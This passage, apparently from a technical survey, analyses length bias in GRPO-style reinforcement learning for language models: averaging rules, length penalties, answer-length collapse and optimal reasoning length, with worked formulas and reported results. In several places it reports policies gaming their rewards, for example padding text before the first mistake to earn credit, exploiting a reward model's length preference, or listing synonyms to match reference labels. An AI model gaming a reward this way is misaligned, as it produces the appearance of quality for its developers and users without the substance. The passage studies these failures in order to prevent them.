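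The arithmetic predicts shorter wrong answers, but Dr. GRPO removes the division by the standard deviation as well as the division by length, so these runs don't isolate the effect of the length term. Removing the division by the standard deviation changes which questions get the most weight, and very easy or very hard questions may have answers of unusual length.

The same paper found the length divisor in five open-source implementations of PPO, including TRL, OpenRLHF and verl, though the PPO formula has no such term. The researchers suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length and dividing by it is harmless. A run labelled PPO can therefore have the same bias as the original GRPO.

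*DAPO* adopted token averaging because excessively long rollouts often contained gibberish and repeated words, which the original rule penalised too weakly. Answer length and the randomness of the policy's outputs then rose to unhealthy levels. The policy also learned less from good long solutions under the original rule. Switching to token averaging raised the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 41 to 42, but the developers valued it more for steadier training and healthier growth in length. They had already added a penalty for overlong answers, so the gain may understate what token averaging would do alone.

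### When correct and wrong answers differ in length

The toy group was symmetrical, but wrong answers are often longer than correct ones. *Cliff* offers a way to work out the pressure on length in such a group. An untruncated rollout of $L$ tokens contains $L-1$ tokens that continue the answer and one that ends it. If each token gets the rollout's advantage $\hat A$, the net pressure to continue is $(L-1)\hat A-\hat A=(L-2)\hat A$. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so the total is

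$$\Phi_{\text{token}}=\sum_i \hat A_i L_i = G\,s\,(\bar L_{\text{correct}}-\bar L_{\text{wrong}})$$

where $G$ is the number of rollouts, $s$ is the standard deviation of their right-or-wrong rewards, and $\bar L$ is an average length. This is where the condition in the previous section comes from, and it also works in reverse: if wrong answers are longer, training shortens answers. *Cliff* concludes that GRPO only amplifies whatever link between length and correctness the policy's samples already have, and that the policy can't exploit length by itself.

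That conclusion holds for token averaging, which is the rule *Cliff* uses. With the original rule, every term gains a factor of $1/L_i$, and the total becomes

$$\Phi_{\text{original}}=-2\sum_i\frac{\hat A_i}{L_i}=2G\,s\,(\bar h_{\text{wrong}}-\bar h_{\text{correct}})$$

where $\bar h$ is the average of $1/L$. An average of this kind depends mostly on the shortest answers, so a single very short wrong answer can reverse the direction.

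In a toy calculation, two correct answers have 250 tokens each and two wrong answers have 50 and 950. The wrong answers average 500 tokens, twice as long as the correct ones, so token averaging should shorten the output, and it does lower the overall average from 375 tokens to 372. Under the original rule, the average rises to 386 because the strong penalty on the 50-token answer shifts probability to all the others, including the wrong 950-token answer, which goes from 25.0% to 25.4%. The share of correct answers still rises from 50% to about 54%, so a chart of the reward would not show the problem.

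The original rule can also shorten answers. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026), which trains a vision model to find objects in crowded images, reports that shorter rollouts were more likely to have positive advantages early in training. It argues that the original rule therefore pushed the model to list fewer objects. The original rule does push in that direction, but it only adds to the pressure that already exists when shorter answers earn more reward. In a toy update with correct answers of 100 tokens and wrong answers of 400, the average length falls from 250 tokens to 241 under the original rule and to 244 under token averaging.

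Both formulas are rough because they treat every token as an equally good place to stop and assume that each answer ends by itself. An answer cut off at the length limit has no ending token, but it usually earns no reward, and the resulting negative advantage discourages such answers.

### A larger effect in GSPO

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) compares the new and old policies once per answer instead of once per token. Its ratio is

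$$s_i=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(o_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/|o_i|}$$

and the clipping limit applies to the whole answer. The exponent brings the division by length back into the gradient. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, or LUSPO, remove it by multiplying each answer's loss by the answer's length.

They consider the length bias "not very significant" in GRPO, because the contributions of correct and wrong answers roughly balance. They consider it much stronger in GSPO, where clipping upsets that balance. In their runs, clipping dropped a correct answer from the update once its ratio had risen by 0.0025 and a wrong one once its ratio had fallen by 0.002, and they report that this removes more wrong answers than correct ones. In the symmetrical toy group, removing both wrong answers leaves only the pressure towards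 short correct answers, and the overall average length falls from 250 to 247. With LUSPO's correction, it stays at 250.

Liu and colleagues also state that high accuracy makes answers shorter and low accuracy makes them longer, but the weights alone don't have that effect. Suppose six of eight answers are correct and half of each kind are short. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one has −1.73, so the totals, 3.46 and −3.46, still cancel. Liu and colleagues' point about balance describes GRPO better, though clipping is probably an exception.

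In experiments where only the loss function differed, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B produced longer answers under GRPO and shorter ones under GSPO. The table compares GSPO with LUSPO on two text models, giving average answer length on validation questions and accuracy on AIME 2024.

| Model | GSPO | LUSPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 2,611 tokens, 11.8% | 3,940 tokens, 14.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 6,757 tokens, 76.7% | 11,014 tokens, 83.6% |

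In GSPO, the correction made answers about 50% and 63% longer, and accuracy rose too, so GSPO had probably been cutting useful reasoning. Liu and colleagues did not run GRPO with and without its length divisor, so their claim that the effect is small in GRPO rests on their argument about balance rather than on an experiment.

LUSPO does not remove a second dependence on length, because it keeps GSPO's ratio. *ReSPO* (2026) explains that GSPO gives two answers the same ratio if their tokens have changed by the same average amount, whatever their lengths. If each token's log-probability has risen by 0.001, a 100-token answer has become 1.11 times as likely and a 400-token answer 1.49 times as likely, but GSPO assigns both a ratio of 1.001. Its correction for the gap between the old and new policies therefore gets weaker as answers get longer.

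### Objections to token averaging

Token averaging has critics too. *Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that the total weight of an answer under DAPO is its advantage times its length. When wrong answers are much longer, the negative weights outweigh the positive ones. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, make the same objection and call it "sign-length coupling". For $k$ correct answers out of $G$, their remedy averages over tokens separately among correct and wrong answers and then combines the two averages:

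$$J_{\text{BA}}=\frac{k}{G}\,\text{mean}_{\text{correct tokens}}+\frac{G-k}{G}\,\text{mean}_{\text{wrong tokens}}$$

In the symmetrical group, Balanced Aggregation gives every token a weight of magnitude 0.001, as DAPO does. The two rules differ when the correct and wrong answers have different total lengths. With correct answers of 100 and 200 tokens and wrong answers of 300 and 400, Balanced Aggregation gives each correct token a weight of 0.00167 and each wrong token −0.00071. Training then favours neither short nor long answers among the correct ones or among the wrong ones, but wrong answers get a weaker penalty per token.

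Huang and colleagues used each rule to train two models on two sets of mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks, first at the best point in training and then at the end.

| Model and training data | Original rule | Token averaging | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 35.8 → 34.5 | 36.0 → 33.6 | 36.3 → 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 34.1 → 31.7 | 35.4 → 32.9 | 34.2 → 33.2 |
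| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 49.5 → 44.8 | 48.8 → 43.6 | 49.3 → 47.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 48.1 → 46.1 | 48.4 → 43.5 | 48.8 → 46.4 |

Token averaging lost the most accuracy after its peak in all four settings, and Balanced Aggregation had the highest final accuracy in three. Huang and colleagues conclude that token averaging suits the 7B model, whose answers vary more in length, while the original rule suits the 1.7B model, which has a larger length gap between its wrong answers and its shorter correct ones. This pattern doesn't always hold, since the original rule scored higher on the 7B model too at the end of training on DAPO-17k. Several of the accuracy gaps are under one percentage point.

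The paper also cites the loss curve as evidence, since the loss stays well above zero under token averaging, but the answer lengths alone explain this. In the group with longer wrong answers, the loss starts at 0.4 because the wrong answers contain 400 more tokens than the correct ones, out of 1,000 in total. The drop in accuracy is a better reason for concern than the level of the loss.

The dispute involves two aims that no weighting by length can satisfy together unless all the answers have the same length. An update follows the gradient of expected reward only if every token has the same weight, whatever the length of its answer. Every answer has the same total weight only if each token's weight is proportional to $1/L$, where $L$ is the answer's length. A July 2026 theorem by Ding and colleagues concerns this conflict between a correct gradient and length neutrality. According to Schwab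 (2026), in *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates*, their analysis relies on explicit realizability assumptions, which concern what the policy can represent. "Length bias" can therefore mean a failure to meet either aim, which is why papers recommend opposite fixes for it.

A biased gradient can still improve the policy. Schwab looks for cases where it doesn't, using one rollout per prompt instead of a group. In one example, a policy fails 10% of the time after 100 steps, succeeds 10% of the time in a single step, and succeeds 80% of the time after 100 steps. Dividing by length favours the one-step success so strongly that the longer success becomes less likely and the failure rate rises. With those probabilities, this happens only if the other outcomes are more than about 33 times as long as the short success.

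Schwab also proves that the reversal can't happen when all successes share one weight and all failures share another, however much the two weights differ. Balanced Aggregation has weights of this form within a group. This counts in its favour, although the proof doesn't cover GRPO's groups. In a separate simulation, learning with the length divisor lost reward at first but later overtook learning without it.

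Gradient noise is another reason to keep some correction for length. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes Dr. GRPO as accepting noisier gradients to reduce bias. *ΔL Normalization* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the instability in training with verifiable rewards to large differences in answer length. Token averaging or a constant divisor is the right choice for removing the original rule's length preference, but it may not give the most stable training.

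### Telling loss-driven from reward-driven growth

Changing the averaging rule can't remove a length preference in the reward. In the previous section's example, four equally good answers ranged from 200 to 500 tokens, and the reward model scored them slightly higher for each extra token. One toy update on these answers raises the average length from 350 to 354 tokens under the original rule and to 353 under token averaging. If answers still grow with a constant divisor, the cause is something other than the averaging rule, most likely the reward.

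The most direct test is to train two policies that differ only in the length divisor, with the same data, reward and treatment of the standard deviation. Comparing GSPO with LUSPO meets this condition, but comparing GRPO with Dr. GRPO doesn't. Developers who can do only one run can compute two sums from each group of rollouts, $\sum\hat A_iL_i$ and $-\sum\hat A_i/L_i$. If both are usually positive, higher-scoring answers tend to be longer and growth is likely under either rule. If only the second is positive, as in the group with wrong answers of 50 and 950 tokens, the original divisor is producing the pressure towards longer answers.

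Plotting the lengths of correct and wrong answers separately also helps identify the cause. If wrong answers get longer while correct ones get shorter, that suggests the original GRPO rule is responsible, whereas a reward model with a length bias favours longer answers whether they are good or bad.

Answer length also depends on the reward. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) varied how strongly a learned reward corrected for length. At the four strengths tested, from no correction to full correction, answer length changed by −35.2%, −4.2%, +12.8% and +33.6%. The uncorrected reward favoured short answers, and the fully corrected one favoured long answers. The paper attributes both changes to the policy exploiting the reward, not to shorter or longer answers being more correct.

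Training data can also change answer length without any flaw in the reward. Liu and colleagues trained their vision-language model with GSPO and saw its answers get shorter when they used one dataset alone, and longer when they added mathematics problems that need more reasoning. Such growth comes from the link between length and correctness and may be useful.

Accuracy helps distinguish useful growth in answer length from padding. *Cliff* uses a teacher model to find the first mistake in each wrong answer, and can give the tokens before it some of the credit that a correct answer earns. Moving from no credit to full credit for these tokens increased the average answer length from 1,506 to 1,959 tokens and reduced accuracy from 65.7% to 64.0%. According to the researchers, the policy could earn credit by extending the part before its first mistake, even if the extra text did nothing to solve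 the problem.

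## Length penalties and how they fail

When a length preference comes from the reward, developers often change the reward itself. The usual method, which Singhal and colleagues tried in 2023, adds a length term:

$$R'_i = R_i + \lambda S_i$$

Here $R_i$ is the ordinary reward of rollout $i$, $S_i$ is a number that usually falls as the answer gets longer, and $\lambda$ sets how much length matters. A good penalty removes padding without teaching the policy to give up early on hard problems. Many penalties fail at this, often because of how GRPO normalises rewards.

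### The main designs

The mildest penalties affect only answers close to the length limit. Training software cuts off any rollout that reaches the limit, and a truncated answer normally counts as wrong. *DAPO* points out that this makes the reward noisy, because the reasoning may have been sound up to the cut. Its developers first masked truncated answers, which means leaving them out of the loss so that they push the policy in neither direction. The score on AIME 2024 rose from 30 to 36. They later added a "soft overlong punishment":

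$$S=\begin{cases}0 & \ell\le L_{\max}-L_{c}\\[2pt] \dfrac{(L_{\max}-L_{c})-\ell}{L_{c}} & L_{\max}-L_{c}<\ell\le L_{\max}\\[4pt] -1 & \ell>L_{\max}\end{cases}$$

where $\ell$ is the answer's length. With their settings, $L_{\max}$ is 20,480 tokens and $L_c$ is 4,096, so the first 16,384 tokens are free. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens loses half a point and earns 0.5 instead of 1. The punishment raised the score from 38 to 41. Each change came on top of the earlier ones, so the size of these gains may depend on the order.

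With masking alone, a finished wrong answer usually gets a negative advantage, while a truncated one has no effect. On a hard problem, the policy is therefore penalised less if it keeps generating until the cut-off. The soft punishment reduces this incentive because the penalty starts before the limit.

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, let the user choose the length. Each prompt states a token budget $\ell_T$, and the reward falls with the distance from it:

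$$S=-|\ell-\ell_T|$$

An answer 500 tokens under budget loses as much as one 500 tokens over, so this term doesn't favour ever shorter answers. A second version treats the budget as a soft upper limit and lets the policy stop early on easy problems. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training a Korean reasoning model with both versions, for about 300 steps with exact targets and then about 100 with upper limits. Budgets were drawn from five values between 1,024 and 16,384 tokens.

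The penalty for Kimi k1.5, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt. Li and colleagues give it as

$$S_i=\begin{cases}0.5-\dfrac{\ell_i-\ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max}-\ell_{\min}} & \text{correct}\\[8pt] \min\Big(0.5-\dfrac{\ell_i-\ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max}-\ell_{\min}},\,0\Big) & \text{wrong}\end{cases}$$

where $\ell_{\min}$ and $\ell_{\max}$ are the shortest and longest lengths in the group. A correct answer gains half a point if it is the shortest and loses half a point if it is the longest. Wrong answers can't gain anything from being short, but long ones still lose.

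Other penalties apply only to correct answers. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, write a version by Arora and Zanette as

$$R'=\mathbf 1[\text{correct}]\Big(1-a\,\sigma\Big(\frac{\ell-\text{mean}}{\text{std}}\Big)\Big)$$

where $a$ is the strength, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, and the mean and standard deviation come from the lengths of correct answers to the same prompt. A wrong answer earns zero whatever its length.

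Penalising length only in correct answers requires a clear line between right and wrong, which a reward model's continuous score doesn't provide. Li and colleagues tried several cut-off scores in chat training, penalising only answers that scored above them. Every cut-off gave a lower task reward than plain GRPO, and answers became shorter than those of the original model.

If a reference answer exists, the penalty can leave a band of lengths around it free. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, trained a model to write replies that a particular person might have written. With $r$ as the reply's length divided by the length of the person's real reply, they subtracted

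$$p=\min\Big\{\lambda_{\text{short}}\max\Big(\tfrac{r_{\min}-r}{r_{\min}},0\Big)+\lambda_{\text{long}}\max\Big(\tfrac{r-r_{\max}}{r_{\max}},0\Big),\ p_{\text{cap}}\Big\}$$

For Reddit comments, the free band ran from 0.8 to 1.1, the weights were 0.45 for short replies and 0.15 for long ones, and the cap was 0.25. If the real comment had 100 tokens, a reply of 40 tokens would lose 0.225 and a reply of 220 would lose 0.15. For chat, the band was wider, from 0.6 to 1.4.

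Li and colleagues multiply the reward by a length factor instead of adding a term. Their method, Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR3), uses

$$R'_i=R_i\cdot\frac{1}{1+\alpha\,\ell_i/\bar\ell}$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the average length in the group and $\alpha$ is the strength. If $\alpha=0.33$, an answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 60%.

### Adding a penalty or rescaling the reward

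Putting the additive reward into GRPO's advantage formula gives

$$\hat A_i=\frac{(R_i-\bar R)+\lambda(S_i-\bar S)}{\sqrt{\sigma_R^2+\lambda^2\sigma_S^2+2\lambda\sigma_{RS}}}$$

where $\bar R$ and $\bar S$ are group averages, $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_S$ are standard deviations and $\sigma_{RS}$ is the covariance. The length term enters the advantage whether or not the answer succeeded. If every answer in the group earns the same reward, everything involving $R$ vanishes:

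$$\hat A_i=\frac{S_i-\bar S}{\sigma_S}$$

The penalty strength $\lambda$ cancels, as the size of a reward model's length bias did earlier, so a tiny penalty has the same effect as a large one.

Suppose a group has four wrong answers of 200, 400, 600 and 800 tokens. The additive penalty in the table is 0.1 points per 1,000 tokens, and GR3 uses $\alpha=0.33$. The last two columns show GR3 with a reward of −1 for wrong answers, as in *DAPO*, instead of 0.

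| Tokens | Additive reward | Advantage | GR3 reward, wrong = 0 | Advantage | GR3 reward, wrong = −1 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −0.02 | +1.34 | 0 | 0 | −0.883 | −1.43 |
| 400 | −0.04 | +0.45 | 0 | 0 | −0.791 | −0.35 |
| 600 | −0.06 | −0.45 | 0 | 0 | −0.716 | +0.53 |
| 800 | −0.08 | −1.34 | 0 | 0 | −0.654 | +1.25 |

The additive penalty strongly reinforces the shortest failure. GR3 leaves all four rewards at zero, so the group gives no signal. The formula then divides zero by zero, but implementations usually add a tiny constant to the denominator. The Kimi term gives wrong answers no bonus, but its advantages for these four answers are +0.82, +0.82, 0 and −1.63, which still favour shorter failures.

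Groups like this are common. In *The Halt Vector* (2026), a paper on shortening reasoning, 17.4% of 3,000 problems had no correct answer in eight attempts. *DAPO* avoids this failure by discarding groups in which all the answers are right or all are wrong.

An additive penalty can also give a wrong answer a positive advantage when a group contains both correct and wrong answers. Suppose only the 800-token answer is correct, and it earns 1. With a penalty of one point per 1,000 tokens, the 200-token wrong answer gets an advantage of +0.17. Above about 1.67 points per 1,000 tokens, that wrong answer outscores the correct one. Under GR3, the correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, the same as without a length penalty.

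GR3 can itself fail when rewards are negative. It multiplies each reward by a factor that shrinks with length, which brings a reward of −1 closer to zero. Longer wrong answers therefore get higher rewards than shorter ones, and training makes wrong answers longer. To prevent this, rewards must be non-negative before rescaling. A right-or-wrong reward can use 1 and 0 instead of 1 and −1. Raw reward-model scores can be negative because their zero point is arbitrary, and standardised scores always include negative values unless they are all equal. Li and colleagues avoid negative rewards by passing chat scores through a sigmoid.

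They also argue that multiplication weakens length control when rewards are low, because the reward scales the length term. This is true before normalisation, but dividing by the standard deviation cancels any reward that all the answers share. If all four answers in the table earned 0.05, GR3 would give them advantages of +1.43, +0.35, −0.53 and −1.25, the same as for four perfect answers. GR3 fully avoids favouring brevity among failed answers only when they all earn exactly zero. A sigmoid never reaches zero, so GR3 can still favour the shorter of equally bad chat answers.

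### How well GR3 works

Li and colleagues compared their method with plain GRPO and with four released models that other teams had trained for shorter reasoning: LC-R1, Laser, AdaptThink and DLER. All the models started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B. Each cell gives accuracy and average tokens.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 52.4%, 13,213 | 92.1%, 3,994 |
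| GRPO | 57.1%, 11,079 | 92.1%, 5,006 |
| GR3 | 60.1%, 7,923 | 94.0%, 1,764 |
| LC-R1 | 47.9%, 7,548 | 89.1%, 1,546 |
| Laser | 51.7%, 4,931 | 92.4%, 1,580 |
| AdaptThink | 51.5%, 11,070 | 90.6%, 2,011 |
| DLER | 49.5%, 3,272 | 93.2%, 1,650 |

The comparison with GRPO is the most informative because the other four models were trained separately, with different data and aims. DLER, for example, used less than half as many tokens as GR3 on AIME, and some developers may accept its lower accuracy in exchange.

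GR3 also produced the chat result described earlier, in which length rescaling raised Qwen3-8B from 77.2 to 92.8 on Arena-Hard-Auto with almost no change in response length. On length-controlled AlpacaEval, Qwen3-8B scored 55.8 with GR3 and 53.5 with GRPO. The gap was larger for Qwen3-4B, which scored 44.1 with GR3 and 33.9 with GRPO, so GR3 avoided the drop that GRPO had caused on that benchmark.

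On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the 7B model scored slightly lower with GR3 (41.6) than with GRPO (42.4), though GR3 used about 30% fewer tokens. GR3's developers attribute its accuracy gains elsewhere to the reward signal being spread over fewer unimportant tokens. Shorter rollouts may also help because they hit the training limit of 16,384 tokens less often, so fewer promising attempts end without an answer.

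### Lost accuracy under caps and relative penalties

A fixed length cap sets the same limit for easy and hard problems. Li and colleagues compared two caps and two strengths of the Arora–Zanette penalty with GRPO and GR3 after 800 training steps.

| Run | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.0%, 12,885 tokens | 87.2%, 5,788 |
| Cap at 4,000 tokens | 32.5%, 3,419 | 86.5%, 1,438 |
| Cap at 8,000 tokens | 34.8%, 6,684 | 87.6%, 2,918 |
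| Arora–Zanette, strength 0.01 | 41.4%, 9,544 | 76.0%, 1,349 |
| Arora–Zanette, strength 0.2 | 41.3%, 10,412 | 60.5%, 1,265 |
| GR3 | 44.0%, 8,760 | 88.7%, 2,405 |

The caps barely lowered accuracy on MATH-500, but they lowered it by 6 to 9 points on AIME, where problems need longer reasoning. The Arora–Zanette penalty maintained accuracy on AIME but lowered it much more on MATH-500, the easier benchmark. In one training example, the policy had to rotate a complex number by 90 degrees. It wrote a single garbled line of trigonometry and gave a wrong answer.

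Li and colleagues blame the division by the standard deviation of length. On easy problems the policy's answers have similar lengths, so the standard deviation gets close to zero and a few extra tokens make an answer look like an extreme outlier. GR3 divides by the average length instead, which doesn't approach zero when the lengths are similar.

GRPO's normalisation probably contributes too. When the answers in a group are all correct or all wrong, the strength of an additive penalty cancels out. That would explain why strengths of 0.01 and 0.2 both ended near 1,300 tokens on MATH-500. GR3 would have the same difficulty with such groups, so its developers drop them from training. Their comparison doesn't separate the effect of this filter from that of the formula.

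### Collapse into very short answers

In the worst failures, answers shrink until the policy hardly reasons. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes length penalties in GRPO as prone to this collapse, often early in training. Li and colleagues found that answers shortened rapidly and performance dropped severely at every strength of additive penalty they tried. Their run with the Kimi term also collapsed, so they left it out of their results.

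Lee, Lee and colleagues looked for the cause in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026). They trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems using GRPO with 16 rollouts per problem. Correct answers earned a brevity bonus of $0.3(1-\ell/L)$, where $\ell$ is the response length and $L$ is the token limit. Wrong answers had a length term with weight $b$. They trained twice with $b=0$ and once with each other value of $b$. Before training, the model scored 88.8% on MATH-500 with 5,553 tokens.

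| Step | $b=0$, first run | $b=0$, second run | $b=0.01$ | $b=0.05$ | $b=0.10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 88.6%, 4,678 | 87.8%, 2,778 | 87.8%, 2,879 | 88.0%, 3,366 | 86.8%, 3,874 |
| 800 | 87.0%, 2,977 | 67.8%, 970 | 65.4%, 1,005 | 62.8%, 832 | 82.8%, 1,812 |
| 1,200 | 84.4%, 2,255 | 59.6%, 591 | 65.8%, 901 | 61.8%, 991 | 66.2%, 1,453 |

All three runs with a length term on wrong answers collapsed, even at a weight of 0.01. Lee and colleagues conclude that penalising wrong answers for length is the main cause. But one of the two runs without that term also collapsed, at about the same time as the run with a weight of 0.01, so these five runs are only weak evidence for a difference. Their wider comparison of 11 reward designs also supports their conclusion, since most designs that did not apply a length term to wrong answers stayed stable.

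The sign of the term is also a problem. Under the printed formula, a wrong answer receives $-b(1-\ell/L)$, which is lowest for the shortest answer and so favours long failures. Their explanation of the collapse assumes a reward of $-b\ell$, which favours short ones. If they trained with the printed formula, the bonus for correct answers caused the collapse, and the term on wrong answers worked against it. That would fit with the run with the largest $b$ collapsing last, which they attribute to chance early in training.

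A brevity bonus for correct answers can cause a collapse by itself, regardless of the sign. When all the answers in a group are correct, the shortest gets the highest reward, so nothing stops the shortening until answers start to go wrong. Even in the run that didn't collapse, answers were still getting shorter at the end, and accuracy was 4.4 points below its starting level.

Answer length can also collapse without a length penalty. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user against the evidence. None of their reward's five components penalised length, yet in an early version the average answer length fell below 60 tokens by step 400. They attribute the collapse to the lack of a minimum length, and say that one-sentence hedges earned nearly equal rewards across a group, which left GRPO with nothing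 to learn from.

This is a better explanation of why the policy kept giving short answers than of why it started. One reward component favoured answers that did not contradict a baseline reply. A short hedge contradicts very little, so short answers may have scored relatively well at first.

To fix the problem, Mohsin and colleagues gave zero reward to any answer under 60 words, began with supervised fine-tuning and used a strong KL penalty. The two models whose answer lengths they report then averaged about 270 to 285 tokens per answer. But their total reward can be negative, so a short answer with a reward of zero can still score higher than a bad long one. Giving short answers the lowest possible reward would be safer.

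*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports an even faster collapse in a model trained on a single example that gave high rewards to bare final answers. Average length fell from 510.7 tokens to 45.7 by step 58. Accuracy on other benchmarks dropped later, so a sudden fall in length can serve as an early warning.

Sometimes a penalty is needed because another part of the reward encourages length. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), plain GRPO shortened responses almost to nothing. The full method, which also graded the reasoning and penalised length, kept length stable. Removing only the length penalty made responses grow without limit.

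### Choosing a threshold and a strength

The threshold can be the same for all problems or set separately for each. In the pool that *The Halt Vector* examined, correct answers averaged about 2,342 tokens on easy problems and 7,365 on hard ones. With a single threshold, about 52% of problems gave GRPO no signal about length. Setting each problem's threshold at the 30th percentile of the lengths of its correct answers cut that share to about 1%.

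In actual training, however, a simple global penalty did better than every per-problem budget. The model trained with it scored 80.3% on a set of competition problems, though its reasoning was only 5.9% shorter. A calculation on stored answers can show that a penalty gives no signal, but it can't predict which penalty will train best.

A length threshold also has to specify which tokens count. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) measured the hidden reasoning and the visible answer separately. Without a penalty, the visible answer grew quickly while the reasoning stayed about the same length; with a penalty, both grew moderately. A limit on total tokens doesn't distinguish the two, so it could cut useful reasoning and leave padding in the answer.

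For the strength, Li and colleagues propose a test that developers can run early in training. An answer with the best reward in its group and average length should not get a negative advantage, which means that

$$\frac{R_{\max}}{1+\alpha}\ \ge\ \text{mean}(R'_1,\dots,R'_G)$$

They choose the largest $\alpha$ that meets this condition in at least 99.9% of groups. This gave an $\alpha$ of 0.33 for mathematics but only 0.00133 for chat, presumably because reward-model scores within a group differ much less than right-or-wrong rewards do. No rule can keep every correct answer from getting a negative advantage. If all the answers in a group are correct, any that are clearly longer than average will get one, however small $\alpha$ is.

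With a length penalty coefficient of 0.00133, the rewards of equally good chat answers of 200 and 800 tokens differ by only about 0.16% in a group that averages 500 tokens. That still kept Qwen3-8B's answer length steady. The sigmoid may help explain why, because it flattens out for answers far better than the reference. Differences in quality then change the reward less, and even a tiny length factor can decide the ranking. In these runs, answers first grew and then got shorter, which fits this explanation.

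A sweep on the 1.5B model shows the cost of a poor choice.

| $\alpha$ | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 30.0%, 16,531 tokens | 83.9%, 5,399 |
| 1.00 | 34.9%, 6,316 | 83.0%, 848 |
| 0.50 | 40.5%, 7,923 | 87.1%, 1,705 |
| 0.33 | 45.2%, 8,381 | 89.3%, 2,214 |
| 0.20 | 45.1%, 10,174 | 88.9%, 2,838 |
| 0.10 | 43.2%, 10,759 | 88.2%, 3,419 |
| 0 (plain GRPO) | 39.6%, 13,054 | 85.6%, 7,138 |

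Setting the penalty too low does less harm than setting it too high. Values from 0.10 to 0.33 all beat plain GRPO on both benchmarks, while 1.00 did worse than plain GRPO on both and fell below the original model on MATH-500.

Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with strict penalties in *AffectGPT-RL*. Their model names the emotions in a video, and it had learned to list many synonyms, which made a match with the reference labels more likely. They tested three factors for multiplying the reward, each of which shrinks as the list grows longer than the reference list. All three stopped the overlong lists, and scores fell only from 68.39 to between 67.60 and 68.05. However, the strictest factor made the reward deteriorate during training.

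The loosest factor was $\log|y|/\log|o|$, where $|y|$ and $|o|$ count the reference and predicted labels. As printed, it equals zero whenever the reference has one label and the model gives two or more, so in that case it is the harshest of the three. A developer should check a penalty at the extremes of the data as well as at typical values.

The strength can also change with the policy's accuracy. Adaptive Length Penalty (ALP), a method that Nohara and colleagues tested, uses

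$$R'=\mathbf 1[\text{correct}]-b\,\ell\,\max(\text{acc},1/G)$$

where acc is the share of correct rollouts for the prompt. With 16 rollouts, each token costs 16 times as much on a problem the policy always solves as on one it solves once. Su and Cardie's method, according to the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), adjusts the coefficient during training as accuracy changes. Lee and colleagues do something similar in a method of their own, which eases off when accuracy drops and resets the budget as correct answers get shorter. They report 62% fewer tokens on MATH-500 with accuracy close to the original model's.

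Leaving wrong answers out of length control may have a drawback too. Nohara and colleagues tried a method that samples 16 answers and trains only on the shortest eight. They expected shorter outputs, but outputs grew longer than with no length control. They suspect that the filter removed long wrong answers from training, so training did not discourage those answers.

### The best reasoning length

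In June 2026, Nohara and colleagues published a direct comparison of reasoning lengths. They trained three models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters on mathematics, using *DAPO*'s recipe but without its overlong punishment. They varied the type and strength of length control and plotted accuracy against average length.

Accuracy often peaked at an intermediate length. On AIME 2024, the best ALP run of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens, while the run without a penalty scored 19.5% with more than 12,000. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B also peaked at an intermediate length on all four mathematics benchmarks and on programming tests. With Qwen3-1.7B, however, the run without a penalty matched or slightly beat the best penalised run.

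These results also count against the idea that additive penalties fail whatever their strength, since ALP is additive and its formula penalises the length of wrong answers too. ALP probably succeeded partly because the runs used *DAPO*'s filter. If that filter selected groups by accuracy, as it does in *DAPO*, it removed those in which every answer was wrong.

The researchers checked two simpler explanations for the peak. Strongly penalised runs process fewer tokens per step and might have learned less, but they still did worse when every run had the same computing time. Very long answers might have hit the token limit during evaluation, but the pattern remained after the researchers doubled the limit from 32,000 to 64,000. Each point on the curve is still a separately trained policy, so the policies differ in more than length.

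The exception was AIME 2025, the hardest of the four benchmarks, where accuracy kept rising with length for two of the models, from 27.4% to 35.6% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 13.3% to 21.5% for Qwen3-4B-Base. The best length there is probably longer than any tested, so a penalty tuned on easier problems could cut reasoning that the hardest ones need.

The best length also depends on how people will use the model. Nohara and colleagues sampled many answers to each problem and recorded whether the most common one was correct. As length increased, it was correct on more problems, even where the accuracy of single answers had levelled off or fallen. Individual answers from the longer-reasoning policies differed from the correct one more often. A developer who plans to take a majority vote over many answers can therefore allow longer reasoning than one who will use a single answer.

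## Repetition and the penalties against it

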